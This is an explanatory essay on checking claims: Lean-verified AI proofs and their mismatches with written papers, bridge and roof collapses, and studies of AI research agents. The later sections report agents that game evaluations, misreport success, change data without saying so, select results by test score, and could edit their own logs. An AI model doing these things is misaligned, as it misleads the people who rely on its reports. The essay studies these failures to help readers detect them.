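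## Machine-checked proofs and the 722 mathematics manuscripts

A proof checker keeps its value however many proofs an agent submits, whereas a hidden set of test questions loses value each time an agent submits a method. After an AI system has submitted 10,000 faulty proofs to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, the next faulty one is no more likely to pass. Mathematics therefore comes closer than other fields to having a decisive test, one that experts accept in advance as settling whether a claim is true. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written proofs, and mathematicians began to find out how much this test settles.

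### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the file first defines a number as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. The statement is that a + b is even whenever a and b are. The proof writes a as 2k and b as 2m, so that a + b = 2(k + m). Lean accepts this only if each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or something it has already checked. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final check, so a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

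Lean checks every step, so it catches a single false step in a long argument, the case where rough checks were weakest. A proof that passes on the 4,000th attempt is also as good as one that passes on the first, whereas the best of 20 method variants may owe part of its score to luck.

Lean cannot check whether the definitions and the statement mean what the reader thinks they mean. In engineering terms, a proof that Lean accepts has passed verification but may still fail validation, because it may be a correct solution of the wrong model. If the file above defined a number as even when it equals 1 × k, every whole number would count as even. Lean would still accept the theorem, but it would be useless. The calculation for Hartford's roof bars had the same kind of fault, since it assumed more braces than the finished roof had.

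Lean also cannot show that a theorem is new or worth knowing. Nor can it help verify the example claim of a rise from 73% to 77%, because no proof can show that a result on 500 old questions will hold for questions nobody has written yet.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. IBTimes' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that this can happen. A different AI model then spent 17 hours writing a Lean version of the proof.

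According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

Four weeks later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. They first show with a school-level example how this can happen. The polynomial

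p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the wrong formula gives −1, while p is 1.) Astra returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the Lean file had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

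The Navier–Stokes mismatches are subtler. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain solution using m + 4 derivatives of its input, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it gives no useful bound when the input's first m + 4 derivatives are small and the next one is enormous. The difference arises because the paper's proof sums an infinite series whose terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the fourth power, which takes one more derivative.

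The second mismatch is in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The bound helps to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. In the paper, it depends on one measure of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean version also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and is derived by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the translation process, in which the AI system uses the paper as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the paper, and if the paper contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

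They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem stands, since the Lean proof is sufficient. The one-derivative difference probably doesn't affect the theorem either, because the functions in the Lean version have derivatives of every order. But the written argument has not been machine-checked, and a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 as printed cannot rely on the Lean code for it. A bridge owner would be in a similar position if a second firm's independent analysis had shown that a bridge was safe. The bridge could open, but the first firm's calculations might still contain a mistake that another engineer might copy.

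Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. That rules out a program that translates every text perfectly, but a specialist can still compare one theorem with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### What the Advisory Group asked for

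The September announcement angered many mathematicians. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement about the misaligned goals of AI companies and mathematics. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, accept no payment for the work.

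The group surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Since they are doing so anyway, it sets out how they should release the results. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks applies. For a proof that nobody understands yet, the company should:

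- formalise it (write it in a language like Lean) as far as possible, and otherwise state how far the formalisation has got
- search the literature, cite earlier ideas and rewrite the proof in normal mathematical style
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
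- deposit the result in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and refrain from using it as marketing
- pay for the work of understanding it, while existing nonprofit bodies decide who receives the money

AGMAI also suggests a machine-readable index that links the statements in a paper to their formal counterparts. An accurate index of the Navier–Stokes paper would have shown readers where Lemma 8.6 differs from the Lean theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues had to work out by hand.

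Thirty-two mathematicians took a similar view of formal proof at Harvard in late October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice, and that subject experts guide the libraries of formal definitions and theorems on which new proofs build.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service at the time.

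The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's important zeros have real part 1/2. According to IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the new result excludes only zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

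OpenAI followed part of the Advisory Group's advice. It gave the number of problems attempted, an average computing cost and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. But it published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

About 42% of the main results in the release have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae, which cites OpenAI's repository. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, puts the number at 300 in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). The two figures agree if each manuscript has one main result, since 300 / 722 is 42%. In that case, no computer had checked the main results of more than 400 manuscripts.

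The first errors appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Infobae (2026), drawing on the news site Retraction Watch, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, assumptions and a citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while a later Infobae report, based on Scientific American, credits outside experts.

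The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because hardly anyone can have read most of the others by then. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That seems right, because Lean reliably catches a wrong sign that breaks a step, as long as the Lean proof contains the same step.

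### How mathematicians judged it

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the unformalised ones, possibly serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, of which there are thousands. For a proof that Lean has checked, the failures make no difference. For the others they matter a great deal. Suppose the model finds 340 correct proofs among 4,000 problems, and for 1% of the remaining 3,660 it writes a wrong proof that nobody notices. The release would then contain

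37 / (340 + 37) ≈ 10%

wrong results. If the model had found the same 340 proofs among only 600 problems, the share would be below 1%. OpenAI did give the total, so readers know that the pool was large. A list of the failures would also show in which fields the model tends to go wrong.

Many of the texts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Lee reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about a high-profile result, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence of an error, because a chatbot's opinion of a proof is much less reliable than a formal check, but it does show that AI systems can disagree about a result.

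Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant, and only one of the seven had a Lean proof. The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a display of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Others were impressed. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had obtained the Riemann result would receive an "instant Fields Medal". These judgements are compatible with the complaints,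 because Kontorovich was talking about the theorem's importance and Bauerschmidt about the experience of reading such papers.

OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Lean cannot check this claim. Anyone with a computer can check a formal proof without access to the model, but other people would have to run the model themselves to confirm how easily it found the proof. Sutherland therefore treats the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can do so.

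### A proof of Yang–Mills existence

Another dispute is about what the formal statement means. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. "Exists" means that its equations define a consistent mathematical object without any approximation. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the mass gap, asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles.

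Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The model had produced a written proof by 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. The company gave both to five physicists, who kept them private during checking, although the Advisory Group called for immediate release.

On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines of it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the formal statement matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. This division of labour is sensible because Lean had already checked the steps, and only people could judge whether the statement matched the problem.

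Woit thinks they judged it wrongly. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he cites Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques establish the properties of the limit. A compactness argument shows that some of a series of ever finer approximations must approach a limit, but it may reveal little about the limit's properties. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is a compactness argument and does not establish those properties.

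Woit is very hostile to the announcement, but the exclusion he quotes is in the official text. On the other side, Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", and Jaffe was one of the five physicists. Both sides can accept every line of the Lean proof. If Woit is right, the proof is correct but establishes a weaker claim than the one OpenAI announced, and rerunning the code would not reveal this.

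By late November the physicists had also released the 1,147 pages and material on two related theories. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes their assessments of those theories as highly incomplete.

| Claim | What the Lean code supports | What remained open in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | the main theorem | whether the 166-page written proof is correct |
| October manuscripts | about 42% of the main results | the other main results, and how well the formal statements match the papers |
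| Yang–Mills | existence as the formal statement defines it | whether that definition meets the prize rules, and whether the written proof is correct |

OpenAI announced two more results on 26 October. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. The other was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI published the model's output for both, and experts have only begun to study it.

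### How to read a machine-checked result

A reader can leave the proof to Lean and start with the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter. The reader can test each definition on cases with a known answer. A definition of "even", for example, should accept 4 and reject 5. Familiar notation can also mislead. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement a − b ≥ 0 is always true, even when a is smaller than b. Someone should also produce at least one object that satisfies all the assumptions, because a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd is correct but applies to nothing.

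The reader should next check the proof for gaps. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any left by "sorry". Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so a fourth needs an explanation. The reader should compile the code on a separate computer instead of relying on the developer's report. The Advisory Group also asks for a "challenge file" containing the theorem's statement without its proof. A program called comparator uses it to confirm that the submitted proof proves that statement and not a similar one.

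Then the reader compares the formal theorem with the one in the paper, including every assumption, range and constant. This is always necessary for the main theorem, and it matters for a lemma if the reader wants to use the lemma or to trust the written argument. AI systems can speed up the search for mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages that worried them, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes, though confirming them by hand was slow. If an AI system finds no mismatch, that proves little. If it translates the Lean proof back into English, someone still has to check that the English matches the code. Woit reports that other groups were using AI agents to produce such translations within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code.

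Finally, the reader should list every result that the proof borrows from work without a formal proof. Suppose a theorem depends on five such results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The same lemma may support many papers, as the construction with the wrong sign supported two, so it makes sense to check the most widely used lemmas first. It also matters which version of a manuscript a reader has, because OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public. A mathematician who downloaded the three faulty manuscripts on 6 October and did not look again could still be relying on them.

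## Noticing warnings and acting on them

Warnings such as sagging and cracks can turn up without a plan, unlike the results of hand checks, independent models, load tests and proof checkers. Someone then has to decide what the warnings mean. At Hartford and in Florida, people saw the warnings and reported them to the designers, who explained them away.

At Hartford, workers assembled the roof frame on the ground, where it already sagged more than the designers had predicted. Brady reports that nobody seems to have dealt with this before the frame went up. Once in place, it sagged more than twice as far as predicted. The designers replied that such differences were normal because their calculations relied on simplifying assumptions. The contractor who fitted the roof panels then found the frame so distorted that the support brackets did not line up with it. The designers were again unconcerned,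 so the contractor cut or extended the brackets to fit. Members of the public complained about the sag, and when the city raised this with the designers, they defended their design. Five years later the roof fell under half the snow load it was designed to carry.

Workers in Florida heard concrete crack loudly on 24 February 2018 as they removed the supports under the new bridge span. They found a crack at the joint that later failed. On 10 March a crew set the span over the road and released the steel rods that squeezed one of its diagonals, and the cracks grew. Two days later the contractor sent the design firm 16 photographs and called some of the cracks large and worrying. According to the NTSB, these were more than 40 times as wide as the 0.4 millimetres that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. The design firm replied twice on 13 March that the cracks were not a safety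 issue, and recommended tightening the rods again. On the morning of 15 March the firm's responsible engineer looked at the cracks in person and told a meeting that there was no safety concern. Nobody closed the six open traffic lanes below, and no outside engineer reviewed the plan for the rods. The span fell that afternoon, just after the crew had retightened the rods.

Neither explanation was absurd, since every calculation simplifies the structure and concrete often cracks for harmless reasons, such as changes in temperature. But in both cases the people whose design was in doubt judged the warnings themselves, and nobody seems to have set a numerical limit beyond which an explanation would no longer be enough.

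Repetition also made the judgment that the cracks in the Florida bridge were safe look better supported than it was. The NTSB lists seven messages and records from the last three days before the collapse that describe the cracks as safe or report no concern, and all seven came from the design firm or repeated its view. When the company hired to retighten the rods asked for an analysis of the bridge first, the contractor told it that the design firm had already confirmed there was no safety issue.

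According to an investigation report quoted by Good Morning America, the engineer should have had the span propped up and the street closed immediately. The NTSB spread the responsibility more widely, finding that five organisations, including the inspection firm, the university and the state's transportation department, made the outcome worse by failing to stop work and close the road, according to Construction Business Owner. WLRN's *After FIU Bridge Collapse* (2019) reports the resulting advice that the state should close the road whenever a bridge develops such cracks. Such a rule settles the response before anyone has a reason to argue about a particular crack.

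### Peck's observational method

The engineer Ralph Peck set out a general version of this idea in a lecture on soil mechanics, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). Builders cannot know the ground completely before they dig. Designing for the worst conceivable ground is expensive, and designing for the likely ground is risky. Peck's observational method allows builders to start with a design for the likely ground if they are ready to change it. O'Brien, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *The Observational Method*, list his eight steps, which in simplified form are:

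1. Explore the ground enough to know its general nature.
2. Assess the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable ones.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure during construction and calculate the values to expect.
5. Calculate the same values for the worst conditions.
6. Decide in advance how to respond to every significant deviation that one can foresee.
7. Take the measurements.
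8. Change the design to suit the actual conditions.

Many engineers express the limits as traffic lights. In the green zone work continues, in the amber zone engineers study the measurements more closely, and at red they carry out the prepared response. The red trigger has to come before the point of damage, because the response takes time. Suppose builders dig a pit beside an old house. They expect the wall of the pit to move 10 millimetres, and the house will crack if it moves 30. If the wall can move 2 millimetres a day and extra props take four days to install, the builders have to act at

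30 − 4 × 2 = 22 millimetres

The green zone must also be wide enough to allow for instrument error. O'Brien and colleagues warn against limits that produce frequent or false alarms. They recommend installing some instruments well before construction, so engineers can learn how much the readings vary with the weather and the seasons.

The observational method is unsafe where the ground or the structure could collapse suddenly, because nobody would have time to respond. The plan for retightening the rods in Florida shows the danger. The design firm expected the cracks to stay the same or shrink, asked for close monitoring and said that work should stop if they grew. The plan resembled the observational method, but the cracks were already far beyond the usual limit when the work began. An inspector watching them from the deck saw no growth.

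The designers at Hartford had plenty of time to act. They had a predicted sag and a measured one, so they had done much of what Peck asks, but they hadn't set a limit on the difference or planned a response if the sag exceeded it. They could have decided, for example, that if the sag exceeded the prediction by 25%, an outside engineer would have to explain the difference before construction continued.

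### Surprise depends on a clear expectation

People notice a deviation only if they have some idea of what to expect. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, tested whether the order in which engineers try changes affects whether they notice deviations. Their subjects were 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering organisation. Each used a computer simulation of a small catapult to try to land a ball as close as possible to a target 2.44 metres away. They could change seven things, including the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and the metal of the throwing arm.

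Savoie and Frey had planted a mistake in the simulation by swapping the masses of the two arms, so the program treated the heavier aluminium arm as the lighter magnesium one. They told the engineers to imagine that a colleague had sent them the simulation and that they were running it for the first time. They did not mention a mistake.

Half the engineers changed one setting at a time and kept each change that helped. The other half followed a standard statistical plan of eight runs, in which any two runs differ in four of the seven settings. Of the engineers who changed one setting at a time, 14 of 27 found the mistake, compared with 1 of 27 who followed the plan. If the two methods were equally good for finding mistakes, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 10,000 experiments.

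Savoie and Frey explain this by noting that people usually make predictions by adjusting a result they already know. An engineer who changes only the arm, from magnesium to aluminium, expects a shorter throw, so a longer one is obviously odd. If four settings change at once, the engineer has to estimate and add up four effects. All four have the same direction only one time in eight. Otherwise, the engineer needs to know the size of each effect, and without that knowledge almost any result looks plausible.

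The engineers' facial expressions support the explanation. Each engineer had to predict every result before seeing it, and two analysts later judged from video whether the engineer looked surprised.

| How the settings changed | Surprised when the mistake affected the comparison | Surprised when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 22 of 26 (85%) | 52 of 131 (40%) |
| Several together | 22 of 46 (48%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |

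In the second group, surprise was almost useless as a sign of the mistake. Even in the first group, the engineers looked surprised at 40% of the comparisons that the mistake did not affect. This is a good reason to set numerical limits instead of relying on surprise.

Knowing more physics also helped, but an engineer would have needed a score more than two standard deviations above the average to make up for the harder procedure.

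The experiment used one simulation, one mistake and one employer, so nobody should expect the same proportions with research papers. Other explanations are also possible. The engineers who followed the statistical plan saw the separate effect of each setting only at the end, when they may have forgotten what they had expected, or they may have trusted the plan too much to question its results. Still, this plan gives the most precise estimates possible for seven factors and eight runs, so a researcher can have good statistical reasons for choosing a procedure that makes mistakes hard to see. Savoie and Frey recommend adding at least a few comparisons simple enough to understand fully.

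An AI agent can easily supply such comparisons. Suppose that in the example claim, the rise from 73% to 77%, the best variant differs from the baseline in four ways. A reader who sees only the two scores has no clear expectation to test. The agent could instead add the changes one by one:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% |
| with new instructions | 74% |
| and more training examples | 74% |
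| and longer training | 74% |
| and a new automatic grader | 77% |

The new grader accounts for 3 of the 4 points, a net 15 answers out of 500, even though it does not change any of the answers. Someone can check which grader was right by reading the answers whose grades changed. The 1-point step at the top of the table is too small to mean anything on 500 questions. This layout is for finding mistakes, and measuring the effect of each change precisely would take more questions and probably a different plan.

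As with a hand check, the reader should write down an expected value for each row before looking at the results.

### Warning signs in research records

A result that is too good is easy to spot if the reader knows the highest possible score. Luo and colleagues set such a ceiling in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects a row of coloured shapes, so that an AI system could not have seen it in training. They made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so even a method that had found the rule should score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, version 2 of The AI Scientist reported 97% or more, including 100% in three. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, but had not trained on the test answers. The final papers did not always mention the changes to the data.

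Another warning is a loss that stays flat during training. The loss measures error, which training is supposed to reduce. For questions with four equally likely options, a model that has learned nothing typically has a loss of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. If the loss is still about 1.39 after hours of training, the data may not be reaching the model, and any reported gain must come from something else. The final score can show the same problem. In five of 20 runs by another system, Agent Laboratory, the method scored between 49.8% and 50.4% on Luo's puzzle, where random guessing would score 50%.

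If the agent leaves runs out of its report, the estimate of how much luck could contribute will be too low. Suppose the agent reports 20 variants, but its log contains 31. Luck alone could then put the winner up to about 4.0 points above the average variant, instead of the 3.6 calculated earlier, and that would be enough to account for the whole gain.

Finally, a number in the paper may differ from the one in the log. For example, the paper may report a score of 77% when the log shows 381 correct answers out of 500, which is 76.2%. The cause may be harmless, such as the agent rerunning the test and saving the wrong file. But the difference means that nobody has compared the two, so the reader should check the other numbers as well.

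### Two studies of automated research

Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist would choose easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misuse metrics, or select results after seeing their test scores.

| Failure mode | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | took the first four on the list in 82% of selections | 47% of choices came from the easiest of five levels when it saw earlier scores, 18% when it did not |
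| Leakage of test data | none found, but undisclosed changes to the data | none found, but undisclosed changes to the data |
| Misuse of metrics | choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions | used neither of the two requested metrics in 30 to 60% of runs |
| Selection by test score | yes | yes, more strongly |

Some of this behaviour is more strange than dishonest. A random choice of four from the 20 benchmarks would produce the first four on the list only once in 4,845 tries. Researchers do not usually pick benchmarks by their order on a list, and a reviewer who looked only for flattering choices could miss it.

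To test for selection, the researchers gave each system five candidate results. In the original set, one candidate had the best scores in training, validation (a trial on separate data before the final test) and the final test. Version 2 of The AI Scientist usually chose it. The researchers then reversed the test scores but kept the training and validation scores the same, so that this candidate had the worst test score. In 49% of trials, the system now chose the candidate with the best test score but the worst training and validation scores, a candidate it had never chosen before.

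Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, observed what agents do when a project goes wrong. They had AI agents attempt four machine-learning projects, from idea to paper, with little human help. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper that was good enough for a conference on AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Six problems kept recurring:

- The agents used outdated software and familiar data formats, even when their instructions called for something else.
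- They replaced difficult methods with simpler ones when they ran into trouble.
- They lost track of earlier decisions and settings during long projects.
- They announced success despite obvious failures.
- They lacked practical knowledge of the field. In one case they went on to test a hypothesis although the baseline's performance was 95% below established benchmarks, so the comparison meant nothing.
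- They designed weak experiments, including one with a single random starting point, which cannot show how much the result varies by chance.

In one of the failed projects, an agent had to combine two complicated methods. It ran into time limits after only 1% of the training steps and rewrote the program to use a simpler standard method. Even if the new program had run perfectly, it would not have tested the original idea. Similarly, the contractor at Hartford altered the brackets, which made the panels fit but removed the most visible sign that the frame was distorted.

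Trehan and Chopra attribute the false announcements of success to how the experiments were judged. The agents judging them relied on reports written by the agents that had run them, and did not look at the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra propose judging results from the raw data, or at least instructing an AI evaluator to ignore the summaries.

Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, used models from 2025, and did not measure how often each problem occurred. Their study cannot show how common these problems are today, but a reader can look for each of them in an agent's records.

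### What reviewers gain from logs and code

Luo and colleagues also measured how much such records help. For each of the four failure modes, they collected 200 AI-generated projects, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was rare, they planted it. The reviewer was another AI model with written rules for what to look for.

| What the reviewer saw | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
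|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The reviewer did no better than chance when given only the paper. Logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%.

The 30% false alarm rate would be a problem because most papers probably do not have any given fault. Suppose 10 papers in 100 have it. With logs and code, the reviewer would flag about 8 of those 10, but also 27 of the 90 sound ones, so only between a fifth and a quarter of the flagged papers would be faulty. The flags would help in choosing which papers to examine more closely, but would be a bad basis for rejecting them. With the paper alone, about 11% of the flagged papers would be faulty, compared with 10% in a random sample.

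A newer AI reviewer would probably do better with the same records. It may not do much better with the paper alone, which lacks some of the evidence.

### When the author controls the evidence

A ductile structure bends a long way before it breaks, so it sags visibly under too much load, whether or not anyone wants it to. A paper's author, by contrast, writes to persuade and can leave out anomalies. An AI agent can omit them without intending to deceive. If it writes the paper from its own optimistic summaries, readers won't learn about flat loss curves or abandoned runs.

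Because of this difference, a paper with no visible problems is much weaker evidence of soundness than a beam that has not sagged. The obvious response is to demand the raw records. For the example claim, these are the settings and times of every run, the loss during training, the version of the code, and the graded answer to each of the 500 questions. A refusal to provide them would be a warning too.

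Records can mislead too. In Florida, the inspection firm's second crack report mislabelled the location of the cracks, and the design firm pointed this out a week later. The two firms' minutes of the meeting on the morning of the collapse also differ. According to the inspection firm's minutes, the responsible engineer said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. The NTSB notes that the design firm's minutes do not include this remark.

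Computer logs can't be fully trusted if whoever did the research can edit them. When Luo and colleagues planted leaked test data in a project, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. They did this openly and for a good purpose, but an agent with access to its own logs could do the same. Other faults may leave no trace in any log. For example, if a model saw the test questions during its original training, the record of a later experiment may look normal.

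Records that the agent cannot change, such as the cloud provider's bill, offer some protection. If each run takes three hours, 20 runs should use 60 machine-hours. A bill for 93 hours suggests 31 runs, even if the agent's log lists only 20. The extra hours might also come from crashed runs or software setup, so the difference is worth asking about but does not prove that anyone hid a result.

The limits for the example claim, like the acceptance criteria for the test itself, should be set before the reader opens the records. Someone other than the agent or its developer should decide whether the evidence has crossed a limit. The figures below are judgments, and a reader who needs more certainty would choose stricter ones.

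| Warning | Limit | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is suspiciously large | more than 8 points above the baseline | search for leaked questions and changed data before using the method |
| The training loss stays flat | a fall of less than 5% in the first tenth of training | stop the run and check that the questions and answers reach the model |
| Runs are missing | any unexplained gap in the log, or a bill more than 10% above the reported hours | ask for the missing runs and recalculate how much of the gain could be luck |
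| Paper and log disagree | a difference of one answer, or 0.2 points | put the claim on hold while someone else recounts the raw answers |
| A change in grading raises the score | more than 1 point | have two people regrade the affected answers without knowing which method produced them |

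## Claims that no quick test can settle

Some claims have no decisive test, such as whether we can infer anything about a large AI model from an experiment on a much smaller one, or whether ten reassuring results make a new system safe to release. Two readers can't settle these by opening an agent's log, as they could to confirm that its report leaves out eleven runs. A critic could fairly object that the engineers' checks therefore work best on research that has the least need for them.

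### The argument from fuzzy tasks

This matters most in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that releases its next model if its AI agents find the model safe, then uses that model to help study its successor. The agents are not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of their own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents' research could still be convincing but wrong, and that the developer could release a dangerous model as a result.

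Tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task has none, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nobody can write down an exact rule for what a bus looks like, but people agree on whether a photograph shows one. In other cases, human judgment is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

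Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't measure what they care about. They want to know what a model will do when it has a real chance to cause serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. So they measure proxies, such as its answers to honesty tests, the behaviour of other models trained to misbehave, or signals inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about what the model would do. A detector may catch 95% of the lies told by a model that researchers trained to lie, but that doesn't guarantee any minimum detection rate for a model that learned to deceive by itself. If agents also begin to invent the proxies, a flaw in a proxy will affect every later study that tries to improve the score on it.

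Training agents for human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Suppose an agent's work contains 10 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 11 and miss 9. If training removes the kinds of error they caught, 1 obvious and 8 subtle errors remain. The work has improved, but reviewers now catch only about 28% of its errors instead of 55%, so a review that finds no errors is weaker evidence that there are none.

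In this example reviewers also miss fewer errors than before, about 6.5 instead of 9. The total would rise only if training disguised errors as well as removing them. If it turned 5 of the 11 caught errors into subtle ones, reviewers would miss about 10.5. Nobody has measured which of these happens in research. But Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such behaviour fairly easily, but it shows that models sometimes learn to appear successful.

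Finally, alignment researchers have no safe way to learn from failure. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, as happened with the theory of the aether. But an overly optimistic estimate of a powerful model's safety could lead developers to release it before anyone finds the error, and the damage might be irreversible. Agents would therefore have to get the fuzzy tasks right the first time.

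The points about proxies and fuzzy judgment are hard to dispute. The last point is more debatable, because researchers can study plenty of harmless failures in today's models. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since many models state their intentions while they reason, but they doubt that methods developed on such models will work on models more capable than people.

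### Starting with the work that people can check

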